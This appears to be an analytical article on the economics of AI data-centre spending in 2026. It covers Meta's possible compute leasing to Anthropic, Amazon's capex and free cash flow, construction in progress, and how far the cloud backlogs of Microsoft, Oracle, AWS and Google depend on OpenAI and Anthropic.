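Bloomberg revealed Meta's cloud business on 1 July 2026, reporting that Meta was considering two products, raw capacity and access to models. Meta's shares rose about 10% on the news, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. Investors had reason to welcome another source of income, because Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

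On 9 July, Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was considering selling computing power and said that doing so "makes sense", but he did not name a price, a customer or a launch date.

On 17 July, news outlets reported that Meta was in preliminary talks to lease computing capacity to Anthropic for two years. Anthropic would pay more than $10 billion in monthly instalments, according to a New York Times report relayed in The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026). CNN also reported the talks. Two weeks earlier, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had predicted a $10 billion deal with Anthropic. They also believed that Meta was close to an agreement to run private copies of Claude on its own machines, at first for its own staff. A forecast of Meta's revenue should leave out the $10 billion until one of the companies confirms the deal, because talks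 and predictions are not a signed contract.

A lease worth more than $10 billion over two years would need little of the capacity Meta is building. Meta could earn $5 billion a year from 100 megawatts at SpaceX's prices, or from about 370 megawatts at Nscale's average price. Its two largest sites under construction will have a combined 2.5 gigawatts.

Meta took its first formal step on 28 September, when it started Meta Enterprise Platform "to help businesses use AI to grow" and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it (Meta, 2026). Such a business could sell models, software or advertising tools, so the launch doesn't establish that Meta has begun renting out chips. Meta has also released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg, in the third-quarter results, called its first frontier model (Meta, 2026). A good model gives Meta something to sell on its own machines, but also more reason to use that capacity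 itself instead of renting it out.

#### Selling without a cloud company's staff

Meta has never run a cloud business. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud employ many salespeople, as well as engineers who help customers when something breaks. They also sell the storage, databases and security tools that companies use alongside AI, and they maintain the certifications that banks, hospitals and governments require before handing over their data. Meta would need years to build all this. Its millions of advertisers are a possible way in, although the person who buys a company's advertisements rarely chooses where it keeps its data. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest selling these advertisers AI tools for sales and marketing.

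A lease to Anthropic needs very little of it. A frontier lab brings its own engineers and software, can negotiate security terms in a single contract and can get its databases from another cloud. Meta would need a small team to agree the deal and technicians to keep the site running, much as it does when it uses the capacity itself. It would need 5,000 business customers, each spending $1 million a year, to earn the same $5 billion a year.

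SpaceX has shown that a company with almost no cloud business can sign such a lease. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think few others could do the same. Neoclouds need long commitments to get financing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google expect other uses of their capacity to be worth more in the long run. That leaves Oracle and Meta. But only a handful of customers need hundreds of megawatts at once, so a seller that loses one may struggle to find another at the same price. If that happened to Meta, it would have to build a sales force, which it lacks, or use the chips itself.

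### A hedge or a sign of overbuilding

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that being able to sell capacity to outside customers lets Meta build early with less risk. They expect most of Meta's new capacity to go to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that trains its frontier models. If that group disappoints, Meta can use the chips to improve its advertising systems, rent them to another lab or sell access to other companies' models.

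A gigawatt of capacity has to bring in $10.9 billion a year. Suppose Meta thinks its models are equally likely to succeed or fail, and that the capacity would be worth $20 billion a year to it if they succeed and $2 billion if they fail. The average is $11 billion, so building barely makes sense. If Meta could hedge by renting out the site for $12 billion a year after a failure, the average would rise to $16 billion.

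But the hedge is weakest when demand for AI is low, which is when Meta would need it most. If Meta's models fail because Claude and ChatGPT are better, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably want the chips. But if they fail because customers want less AI than expected, other companies will have spare chips too, which would lower the rent. With a rent of $5 billion after a failure, the average in the example is only $12.5 billion, and Meta loses heavily in the half of cases where its models fail.

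The Decoder takes the less flattering view. Meta bought its chips to build better models, so if it has capacity to spare, those models apparently don't justify buying so many. On this reading, the rent reduces the cost of having bought too many chips. A ready market for spare chips may even encourage overbuying, because managers who expect to find renters have less reason to forecast their needs carefully.

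A company can have spare capacity without having overbuilt. Data centres open in large blocks, while the company's own needs may grow gradually, so even a well-planned site can be partly empty for a while. That could explain a lease of a few months. It is a weaker explanation for the two-year lease that Meta and Anthropic reportedly discussed, which would take up two years of a five-year earning life, probably the years that bring in the most revenue.

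SpaceX's first lease looks like the result of overbuilding, at least for Grok's needs at the time. SpaceX described the capacity as unused in its prospectus, and Anthropic leased a whole site. The mistake turned out to be very profitable because chips were scarce. Its later building is harder to call a hedge. SpaceX now expects training Grok to take only about a tenth of its computing, so investors should judge most of its new sites as rental property.

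The case for a hedge is stronger at Meta. In the first half of 2026 it was still contracting for gigawatts of other companies' capacity on top of its own construction, which would be odd if it believed it already had too much. Its advertising business can also use chips its researchers don't need, and Muse Wonder's release suggests Meta hasn't given up on its models. Meta could still be overbuilding, because a company can keep buying too much for years while a shortage lets it rent out the excess.

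### Microsoft has customers waiting on both sides

Microsoft faces the same choice, but some of the capacity it keeps also serves paying customers. Its chips run Copilot, the AI assistant it sells with programs like Word and Excel, and GitHub Copilot, a version for programmers. They also serve its researchers and Azure customers.

Amy Hood told analysts in January 2026 that Microsoft allocates capacity first to growing use of its own products, then to research and development, and that Azure's customers get what remains. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in the last quarter of 2025. Hood said growth would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that Microsoft brought into service in the previous two quarters. She didn't say how far above, so Azure could have lost much more than one percentage point of growth.

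That cost is worth paying if a chip earns more from Copilot than from Azure. Microsoft can check this better than SpaceX can for Grok, because Copilot's customers already pay for subscriptions. Microsoft still has to forecast part of the value, since some customers will leave if Copilot is slow and others may pay more as it improves. The value of chips used for research is as hard for Microsoft to estimate as it is for everyone else.

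When Microsoft turns away an Azure customer, it also loses the sale of other services alongside the computing capacity, and a customer that has moved its data to AWS may not come back. SpaceX has no such services to sell, so rent is nearly all it gives up by keeping capacity for itself.

When chips are scarce, Azure's growth is a poor measure of demand because it also depends on how many chips Microsoft allocates to Azure. Moving a GPU from Azure to Copilot lowers Azure's revenue and raises another division's, so an investor who looks only at Azure misses the gain. Similarly, some of Azure's 48% growth in the third quarter of 2026 could have come from Microsoft giving it a larger share of the chips, without any change in demand.

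## Measuring the delay between spending and revenue

An owner pays for a site long before it can rent out or use any of the chips there. The earlier calculations assumed that the $45 billion site opened and filled up on the day its owner paid for it. The delay lowers the owner's return. It also makes a fast-growing builder's accounts hard to interpret, because much of this year's new revenue comes from sites it paid for a year or two ago, when it was spending much less.

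### From land to the first bill

In an April 2026 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Andy Jassy wrote that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings, chips and networking 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, depending on the component. In July he told analysts that Amazon starts paying for a data centre two years before it can install servers there, but typically buys the servers only a few months before they go into use, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

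The table breaks this into stages. The lengths are rough, chosen to fit Jassy's account, and they vary a great deal between sites.

| Stage | Rough length | Cash | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power agreement | 6 months to several years | Price of the land, deposits for power equipment | None on land |
| Construction | 12 to 24 months | Instalments to contractors | Starts when the building is ready for use |
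| Chip delivery | 1 to 3 months | The largest payments | None while chips are in boxes |
| Installation and testing | 1 to 3 months | Wages and small parts | None until the machines are ready for use |
| Customer acceptance | 2 to 6 weeks | Little | Starts on the machines around now |
| First bill | 1 to 2 months until the customer pays | Starts to come in | Continues |

The power agreement is the hardest stage to predict, because a new grid connection can take longer than constructing the building. Once the builder has land and power, it pays contractors as the work advances and orders chips to arrive when the first hall is ready. Technicians then connect the racks to the network and cooling system and run the machines hard to find faulty parts. A large customer usually runs its own tests before it accepts the capacity and starts paying. Big sites open one hall at a time, so the first hall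 may earn rent while contractors are still building the last.

Some contracts shorten the wait for cash by having customers prepay. IREN's customers pay before the chips arrive, though the seller can't count the money as revenue until it provides the capacity. A late site lengthens the wait and can also put the contract at risk. Google could have ended its SpaceX lease if the chips had not been ready on time.

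Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use, whether or not customers are paying to use it. A finished building therefore reduces profit even while it stands empty, but chips still boxed in a warehouse don't, because they aren't ready for use.

Suppose the owner of the example site pays the $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling evenly over the two years before the equipment arrives, then pays $30 billion for the equipment three months before opening. At a 10% cost of capital, this normal delay raises the revenue the owner needs from $10.9 billion a year to about $11.3 billion, an increase of only 4%.

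Chips that arrive at an unfinished building cost the owner much more. If the equipment waits a year and then earns for five, the owner needs $0.8 billion more revenue a year. If newer chips still come out on schedule, so that the wait uses up one of the five earning years, the owner needs $2.5 billion more a year. A builder therefore has good reason to finish the building first, even if it then stands empty for a few weeks.

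Buying servers late also lets Amazon change its mind. Jassy said Amazon wouldn't buy them if the demand wasn't there. In the example, an owner that stopped before buying servers would have spent $15 billion on a building instead of $45 billion on a full site. But a company can be committed to spending before it pays. When chips and memory are scarce, buyers may have to promise to take them long before they pay, and a cloud provider that has already signed a five-year contract has to supply the capacity.

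### Why a growing builder burns cash

Suppose every $1 a builder spends returns 30 cents a year for five years, starting the year after the spending. The builder gets back $1.50 in total, for an internal rate of return of about 15%. If it spends $100 every year, it eventually collects $30 a year from each of the previous five years' projects, or $150 a year. Its free cash flow is then $50 a year, half of its spending.

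Now suppose the builder increases its spending by 50% a year, from $100 in the first year to $759 in the sixth. Its spending over the first five years totals $1,319, which returns $396 in the sixth. Free cash flow that year is minus $364, or minus 48% of the year's spending, although every project is earning what the builder expected.

For any steady growth rate g, written as a decimal:

**Free cash flow ÷ this year's spending = 0.30 × (1 − (1 + g)⁻⁵) ÷ g − 1**

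This contains the same expression that gave the value of five yearly payments, with the growth rate in place of the cost of capital. If spending grows 15% a year, last year's spending was this year's divided by 1.15, and the rent from it is smaller by the same factor. So when spending grows at the internal rate of return, the rent from old projects exactly pays for the new ones. If it grows faster, free cash flow is negative.

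The table compares these projects with bad ones that return only 15 cents a year and so lose a quarter of the money.

| Yearly change in spending | Free cash flow, good projects | Free cash flow, bad projects |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | +208% of spending | +54% |
| Flat | +50% | −25% |
| Grows 10% | +14% | −43% |
| Grows 15.2% | 0% | −50% |
| Grows 50% | −48% | −74% |
| Doubles | −71% | −85% |

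At 50% growth, both builders have deeply negative free cash flow, so an outsider who sees only that figure can't tell which one is wasting its money. Positive free cash flow doesn't show that a builder's projects are good either. A builder with bad projects produces plenty of cash while it cuts spending, because it still collects rent on the larger purchases of earlier years.

The two builders look different once spending stops growing. If the first holds its spending at $759 after the sixth year, its free cash flow is minus $166 in the seventh year and plus $17 in the eighth. The free cash flow of the builder with bad projects never turns positive. It is still minus $190 in the eleventh year, when all the projects still earning date from the years of flat spending.

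If the rent starts a year later, the good projects' internal rate of return falls from 15% to 11%, and the cash shortfall at 50% growth rises from 48% of spending to 65%. An outsider could not tell from the shortfall alone how much of it came from the delay and how much from growth.

Jassy makes the same argument about AWS. He expects its free cash flow to recover when revenue grows faster than capital spending, and says AWS went through the same cycle when ordinary cloud computing first took off. That precedent is encouraging, but he acknowledges that demand grew more gradually at the time. AWS also had to recover less of its money from chips that may earn revenue for only five years.

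### Amazon's third quarter of 2026

AWS's quarterly revenue grew 39% to $46.0 billion, while Amazon's free cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026 fell to minus $42.4 billion. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion for 2024 and $11.2 billion for 2025. It was $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026 and minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, according to Fortune (2026).

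Amazon uses more than one definition of capex, so the figures need labels.

| Figure | Period | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| $54.2 billion | April to June 2026 | All purchases of property and equipment |
| $75.9 billion | July to September 2026 | "Cash capex": those purchases minus incentives and the proceeds of selling equipment |
| $210.7 billion | Twelve months to September 2026 | Cash capex, the amount that free cash flow subtracts |
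| About $220 billion | Calendar 2026, planned | Cash capex |

The first figure comes from Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026), an investment note, and the second from 龙's account of the October call. All four cover the whole company. The $220 billion includes robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026), though Amazon says most of it is for AWS. Amazon raised the plan from $200 billion in July because memory had become more expensive, so part of the increase buys no extra capacity.

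The plan also implies a sharp drop in spending in the fourth quarter. Amazon's cash capex was $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Spending over the first three quarters totals about $173 billion, which leaves only about $47 billion for the fourth. Either Amazon made some large payments early, in the third quarter, or it will exceed the plan. Jassy expects significantly higher spending in 2027, so a low fourth quarter would be weak evidence of the trend.

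#### What the negative cash flow reveals

Amazon's operations brought in 29% more cash than a year earlier, but free cash flow fell because cash capex rose 82%, from $115.9 billion to $210.7 billion.

Jassy told analysts that Amazon breaks even on servers and networking equipment in a little less than three years, and that most AI capacity is now sold on contracts of at least five years. Equipment that earns back a third of its cost each year has an internal rate of return of about 20% over five years, or 24% over six. Jassy treated the buildings separately, and if the same cash also has to pay for them, in the proportions of the example site, the return falls to about 11%. Spending growth of 82% a year would make free cash flow negative at any of these returns, so the actual figure of minus $42.4 billion does not establish which is right.

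Amazon's total also doesn't show how much cash AWS itself is using. If depreciation was still 19% of AWS's revenue, adding it back to the quarter's operating profit gives roughly $26.5 billion of cash before tax. Most of the quarter's $75.9 billion of capex was for AWS, so AWS's share was at least about $38 billion. AWS was therefore almost certainly spending more than it brought in, and Amazon had to cover the difference from its other businesses, new borrowing and savings. Rivkin notes that Amazon's long-term debt nearly doubled in the first half of the year, to $128.9 billion.

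#### Matching revenue with the right year's spending

A better test compares new revenue with the spending that produced it. AWS's third-quarter revenue was $184 billion at an annual rate, about $52 billion more than a year earlier. Dividing that increase by Amazon's capex over the same twelve months gives 25 cents of new annual revenue for each dollar spent. Dividing it by capex in the twelve months before that gives 45 cents. The example site needs about 24 cents to earn its cost of capital, so AWS either barely earns its own or comfortably exceeds it, depending on how long its spending takes to produce revenue.

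Jassy's account suggests an answer between the two ratios. Servers start earning revenue within months, so a good part of the year's spending was already producing revenue, while much of the money for buildings was not. Neither ratio is precise, even with the right delay. The capex includes warehouses, and some of it replaced old servers, so AWS's returns look lower than they are. But AWS also gained revenue by raising prices and selling software, which needs few new chips, so the returns on new sites look higher than they are.

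Amazon forecasts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028. If AWS brings in $50 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion. Two years of 40% growth would raise that to about $345 billion, an increase of $169 billion.

That increase would justify the spending under fairly harsh assumptions. Suppose capex is $220 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, all of it counts as spending on AWS, and each dollar has to bring in 24 cents a year, as at the example site. AWS would need $126 billion of extra revenue by 2028, which requires growth of about 31% a year. At 25% a year, it would gain only $99 billion. The $300 billion is an assumption, since Amazon has not given a figure for 2027, and the calculation ignores revenue that AWS will lose as it retires old chips.

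The forecast is also consistent with Amazon's building plans. Jassy expects AWS to double its power capacity between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, or about 41% growth a year. If revenue follows a year later, AWS can meet the forecast without earning more per megawatt. It would miss if sites opened late or rents fell, and the prices in contracts signed during a shortage may be hard to repeat. Amazon says it already has customer commitments for a substantial part of its 2026 AWS spending. It expects much of that spending to produce revenue in 2027 and 2028, so outsiders will not be able to check the result for some time.

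### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The other large builders are at different points in the same cycle. The figures for Microsoft and for Meta's plan come from Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026), and the Alphabet cash figures come from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Capex planned for 2026 | Free cash flow | What capex counts |
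|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | Purchases, minus incentives and sale proceeds |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | About $200 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | Purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $175 billion | Expected to be positive for the year to June 2027 | Purchases and finance leases |
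| Meta | n/a | Up to $145 billion | Apparently negative | Purchases and repayments on finance leases |

The four plans total about $740 billion, but their definitions of capex differ too much for a strict ranking. Microsoft's capex still includes some leases, even after its change to the useful life of buildings, so subtracting the $45.2 billion from its operating cash flow would not give its free cash flow. Amazon's figure excludes all leased assets.

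Microsoft's forecast of positive free cash flow doesn't show that its data centres earn more than Amazon's. Microsoft has very profitable software to help pay for its data centres, and it leases much of its space, which delays some of the payments. A company whose spending grew more slowly would also have better cash flow, even if its projects earned the same.

Herrera writes that Meta's cash on hand had turned negative, which probably refers to free cash flow, since a company can't hold a negative amount of cash. In the third quarter, Meta's revenue rose 26% and its costs rose 68%, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%, according to the company's results. Those costs include staff and other expenses as well as data centres. But Meta is an example of how the delay can affect a company without a cloud business. New capacity adds depreciation and running costs immediately, but has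 to pay for itself through better advertising or products that may take years to earn anything.

#### Why Alphabet's shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. It was the company's largest one-day fall since it went public 22 years ago, according to Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), and it cost shareholders roughly half a trillion dollars.

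Google Cloud was not the reason, as its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion and its margin widened to 36.2%. Company-wide revenue missed analysts' forecasts by only 0.3%.

Search was a bigger disappointment. Gerut reported that its revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected and down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9%. People were making more searches, but Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, earned less from them and had held back advertising growth. Google did not say by how much. Investors feared that AI answers were replacing the pages on which Google sells most of its advertisements.

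Others blamed Alphabet's spending. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter, $9.1 billion less than it spent on property and equipment. The analyst Luke Lango told clients that investors were punishing Alphabet for funding AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares.

Lango also thought investors were overreacting to an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, which he called "accounting noise". But even without that loss, earnings would have fallen about 34 cents a share short of expectations. The loss reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, to $2.12, and analysts had expected around $3.01, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

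Search seems to explain most of the fall better than spending does, because it was the newest bad news. Free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter, and Alphabet did not raise its spending plan for 2026. But the two worries reinforce each other, because advertising pays for much of the building. Gerut gives expected capex of $300 billion for 2027, although Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said only that it would "increase significantly". If Alphabet spent $75 billion a quarter and cash from operations did not grow, the shortfall would be about $33 billion a quarter. The $84.8 billion from the share sale would cover that for less than nine months. If Search keeps slowing, Alphabet will have to borrow more, sell more shares or build less, even if customers use all of each new data centre's capacity from the day it opens.

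### Construction in progress and idle chips

Construction in progress is the cost of assets that a company has acquired or is building but that aren't yet ready for use. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI spending who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has argued that the large construction-in-progress balances in these companies' accounts mean that chips are sitting idle. Chips waiting for a finished building do count, but so do half-built data centres, substations, cooling systems, racks that technicians are testing and some of the interest on money borrowed for construction. Amazon's balance can also include unfinished warehouses.

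Even without unplanned delays, the normal wait before assets enter service would produce a large balance of assets in progress. That balance is roughly yearly spending multiplied by the average wait. Suppose Amazon spends a third of its $220 billion on buildings and power equipment that wait a year on average, and the rest on servers that wait three months. About $73 billion of construction and $37 billion of servers would be in progress at any time, a total of $110 billion.

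If the servers waited a year instead, the total would be $220 billion. A balance of $110 billion is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A balance that kept growing faster than spending would be a warning, although the cause could be a shift towards buildings, which take longer to complete. To tell whether buildings were the cause, investors would need companies to report unfinished buildings and uninstalled equipment separately.

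Amazon's statements about installation address only part of Zitron's argument. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. His statement is good evidence that few installed chips are idle, but it doesn't cover chips still in boxes. If accelerators normally arrive three months before they go into service, Amazon has about 560,000 of them waiting or under test at any time. Zitron is right in the limited sense that some chips are idle, but these are ordinary inventory, like goods in a shop's stockroom.

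The wait is sometimes longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it was short of finished buildings with power. Such shortages are the best support for Zitron's argument, but they suggest slow construction rather than a lack of customers, since Microsoft was turning away Azure business at the time.

Chips in storage also make the owner's accounts look better than they should. If $10 billion of chips with a five-year life sit unused for a year, the owner avoids $2 billion of depreciation that year, and its operating profit is the same as if it had never bought them. The money still costs it about $1 billion at a 10% cost of capital, and the chips are a year closer to competing with a newer generation. Free cash flow is a better measure for finding such chips because it falls when the owner pays for them, but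 it falls just as much for chips that will start earning next month.

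## Checking whether contracted revenue will arrive

Companies often point to signed customer contracts to justify spending billions of dollars on sites that don't yet earn anything. In autumn 2026, Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and Google Cloud had about $2.5 trillion of contracted revenue they had not yet earned, equal to nearly four years of revenue at their latest quarterly rates. Roughly two-fifths of it appears to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both would have to grow several times over to pay what they have promised.

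### What backlog counts and leaves out

Backlog is the value of signed contracts still to be delivered, and its main accounting measure is remaining performance obligation (RPO). If a customer signs up for five years of capacity at $20 million a year, the seller adds $100 million to its backlog and removes $20 million each year as it delivers the capacity, even if the customer prepays.

Backlog includes only amounts that the customer is bound to pay. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google run to 2029 but add only several months' rent, because the customers can leave early. Backlog excludes likely renewals and deals still under negotiation. It also excludes on-demand rentals and tokens beyond any minimum the customer has agreed to buy, so AWS could in principle double its Bedrock sales without changing its backlog.

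Backlog also does not measure profit. An owner that leased the example one-gigawatt site for five years at $9.5 billion a year would add $47.5 billion to its backlog, even though the site would return less than 6% a year.

Whether a backlog is worth its face value depends on how soon it turns into revenue, which customers owe it, whether they can pay, and whether the seller will have the capacity to fulfill the contracts.

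### Microsoft's $677 billion

Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year. The backlog includes subscriptions to programs like Word and Excel as well as Azure contracts, so Microsoft needs few AI chips to deliver part of it.

In July, Microsoft told analysts that about 30% of its $678 billion backlog, or $203 billion, would become revenue within twelve months, and that the backlog's average duration was 2.3 years. Six months earlier, 25% of a $625 billion backlog, or $156 billion, was due within a year. The share due within a year has risen, but most of the backlog's growth is still in revenue due later. Over the year to June, the part due within twelve months grew 37% and the rest grew 112%.

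Microsoft's backlog barely changed between June and September, even though the company was due to deliver roughly $50 billion of it that quarter, so it must have signed about as much in new contracts. Yearly growth will soon look much worse because the year-earlier figure will include OpenAI's largest Azure contract, which entered the backlog in the last quarter of 2025. If the total is still $677 billion at the end of December 2026, yearly growth will drop from 73% to 8%.

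#### How much of it OpenAI owes

Microsoft (2026) said in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog, or roughly $281 billion. It has not disclosed a newer share, but in July it said the backlog had grown 84% in a year, and 25% excluding OpenAI.

Those rates allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's share of the backlog in June 2026. The backlog a year earlier was $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. If OpenAI had owed none of that, the other customers' backlog would have grown to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the total. But the January figures imply that OpenAI had about $29 billion of contracts at the end of 2024. If it still owed that much in June 2025, it owed about $254 billion in June 2026, a little under 40% of the total. The share has probably fallen since January, because OpenAI has been using up its contracts while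 other customers signed new ones. All of the backlog's growth between March and June came from customers other than frontier labs.

Microsoft also said in July that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from outside the frontier labs. This is consistent with OpenAI's large share of the backlog, because revenue measures only what Microsoft has already delivered. Many ordinary businesses sign fairly short contracts and then renew, so the backlog includes only a small part of what they are likely to spend. OpenAI signed for years of capacity at once, and Microsoft has yet to provide most of it.

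The 90% figure is already becoming outdated. OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June, about 11% of Microsoft's cloud revenue, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). It brought in $10 billion in the following quarter, which Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) also reports. If Microsoft counts all of that as cloud revenue, OpenAI's share has risen to about 16%. The share will probably keep rising as Microsoft delivers more of the contract, so an investor who relies on the 90% figure will underestimate how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI.

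#### Delivery and payment

In July, Amy Hood said that demand for Microsoft's capacity still exceeded supply and that Azure quickly sold any capacity that became available early. Microsoft had added a gigawatt in the June quarter and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years. In its largest regions, it had also nearly halved the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them to use. The main supply risk is late delivery, which usually postpones revenue but can also give a customer the right to leave.

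Most of Microsoft's backlog comes from customers other than OpenAI. They are numerous and spread over many industries, so they are unlikely to all stop paying at once. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June. The September balance equals about 66 days of OpenAI's payments at that quarter's rate, which looks like ordinary business credit. If the balance kept growing faster than OpenAI's purchases, that would be an early sign of trouble.

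Microsoft reports its backlog after subtracting reserves, so the $677 billion figure is already somewhat conservative. Hood didn't say in January how large the reserves were or what share related to OpenAI.

### The labs' share of the four backlogs

The table compares the four backlogs with what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised each seller. The AWS figure comes from 鲍奕龙's account of Amazon's October call. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Google figure from Alphabet's quarterly filing.

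| Seller | Backlog | Years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate | OpenAI's commitment | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | 2.6 | $250 billion | $30 billion |
| Oracle | $664 billion (August 2026) | 8.6 | About $300 billion (estimate) | n/a |
| AWS | $578 billion (September 2026) | 3.1 | $138 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Google Cloud | $568 billion (September 2026) | 4.6 | n/a | About $200 billion (press report) |

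Each commitment is the amount at signing, so it includes capacity the lab has already used and may leave out later additions. OpenAI made its Azure commitment in October 2025. It announced a $38 billion contract with AWS the next month and added $100 billion to it in February 2026. Anthropic announced its Azure commitment in November 2025 and its AWS commitment, which runs for ten years, in April 2026. The $200 billion for Google comes from a report in The Information in May 2026, not from either company.

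These commitments add up to about $1 trillion, or 41% of the four backlogs. For Microsoft, the total counts only the $250 billion contract, because the $281 billion that OpenAI owed in December 2025 probably included most of it. The four backlogs may also overlap. For instance, Oracle is a customer of AWS, and if it resells any of that capacity, both companies' figures could include the same machines.

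The revenue column uses Microsoft Cloud revenue for Microsoft and whole-company revenue for Oracle. Google's backlog is for all of Alphabet, though most of it is for cloud services. Even with these differences, Oracle's backlog depends most on construction that hasn't happened yet, because the company has sold more than eight times what it currently delivers in a year.

#### Oracle has to keep building at a record pace

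Oracle's management expects about half of the company's backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to 龙's account of the September call. That half is $332 billion, or an average of $111 billion a year, compared with Oracle's current revenue rate of about $77 billion a year from all its businesses.

Delivering it would be hard but looks possible. If all of the $332 billion were for AI capacity, and Oracle earned Nscale's average of $13.5 million per megawatt a year, it would need an average of about 8.2 gigawatts in use over the three years. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts between June and August, its best quarter, and about 1.2 gigawatts in the whole of the year before. If it delivered another 850 megawatts in each of the twelve quarters, it would have about 7 gigawatts in use on average, which would bring in $288 billion. Oracle could meet its forecast at that pace because some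 of the backlog is for software, which needs much less capacity.

Analysts asked Oracle about possible delays at its sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Management replied that neither site would affect its revenue forecast for the year to May 2027. It added that large sites open in stages, so one late building would not leave a sudden gap in revenue. This reply addresses the current year but not the following two, when Oracle needs most of the revenue. The New Mexico site still needed air permits for the fuel cells that will power it.

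Oracle has also changed the kind of contract it signs. In the quarter, it added more than $30 billion of AI contracts that management said would require no additional money from Oracle, because customers are prepaying or supplying their own hardware. These contracts are safer, but they won't bring in revenue until the fiscal year ending May 2028 or later. If the customer supplies the chips, Oracle will probably earn less per megawatt than from an ordinary rental.

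The older OpenAI contract remains the greater concern. The rating agency S&P has lowered Oracle's credit rating, partly because the company depends on a few large customers, according to 杨 in *甲骨文大涨！云业务收入增长121%超预期，RPO达6640亿美元，上调全年业绩指引*. Separately, Oracle has to pay for construction in the meantime, which involves a great deal of debt.

#### AWS and Google

If AWS's $578 billion backlog includes all the announced contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs account for about 40% of it. Both contracts are unusually long, so the labs' share of the revenue due in the next year or two is probably smaller. Andy Jassy calls the backlog diversified, and it is less concentrated than Oracle's.

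AWS's backlog alone doesn't support Amazon's growth forecast. If AWS grows 40% in both 2027 and 2028, it will bring in about $590 billion over the two years. That is slightly more than its entire backlog, much of which isn't due until the 2030s. Amazon is therefore counting on a great deal of revenue that customers haven't yet committed to, such as new contracts and pay-as-you-go sales. It has long earned money this way, so the forecast isn't unreasonable.

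Crux AI, a joint venture partly owned by Google, accounts for $16.8 billion of Google's backlog. It may also include some sales of complete TPU systems. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief executive called these sales a meaningful contributor to growth. A hardware sale can become revenue as soon as Google delivers the system, while a rental produces revenue for years. A backlog with more hardware would therefore turn into revenue faster, but Google would need new sales sooner to replace it.

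Alphabet has committed to spend more than its customers have committed to pay it. It has agreed to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other items such as video rights, and has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that haven't started. Much of this is for Search, YouTube and Google's own research, so it isn't directly comparable with the $568 billion backlog. But Alphabet would still owe its suppliers if a large cloud customer stopped paying.

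Google has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant can't pay its rent, Google may have to. If that tenant is also a cloud customer, Google could lose its revenue from that customer and owe the rent at the same time.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

The contracts run for about three to ten years, so the labs' yearly bill is a more useful figure than the $1 trillion total.

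OpenAI was paying Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. If OpenAI's Oracle contract turns into revenue at the same pace as the rest of Oracle's backlog, OpenAI will pay Oracle an average of about $50 billion a year over the next three years. Its AWS contracts add about $17 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly over eight years. The total is about $107 billion a year.

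Anthropic's new terms with SpaceX cost about $37 billion a year. Its Google commitment, spread over five years, and its AWS commitment, spread over ten, add another $50 billion a year, for an annual total of about $87 billion excluding Azure. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as new sites open.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
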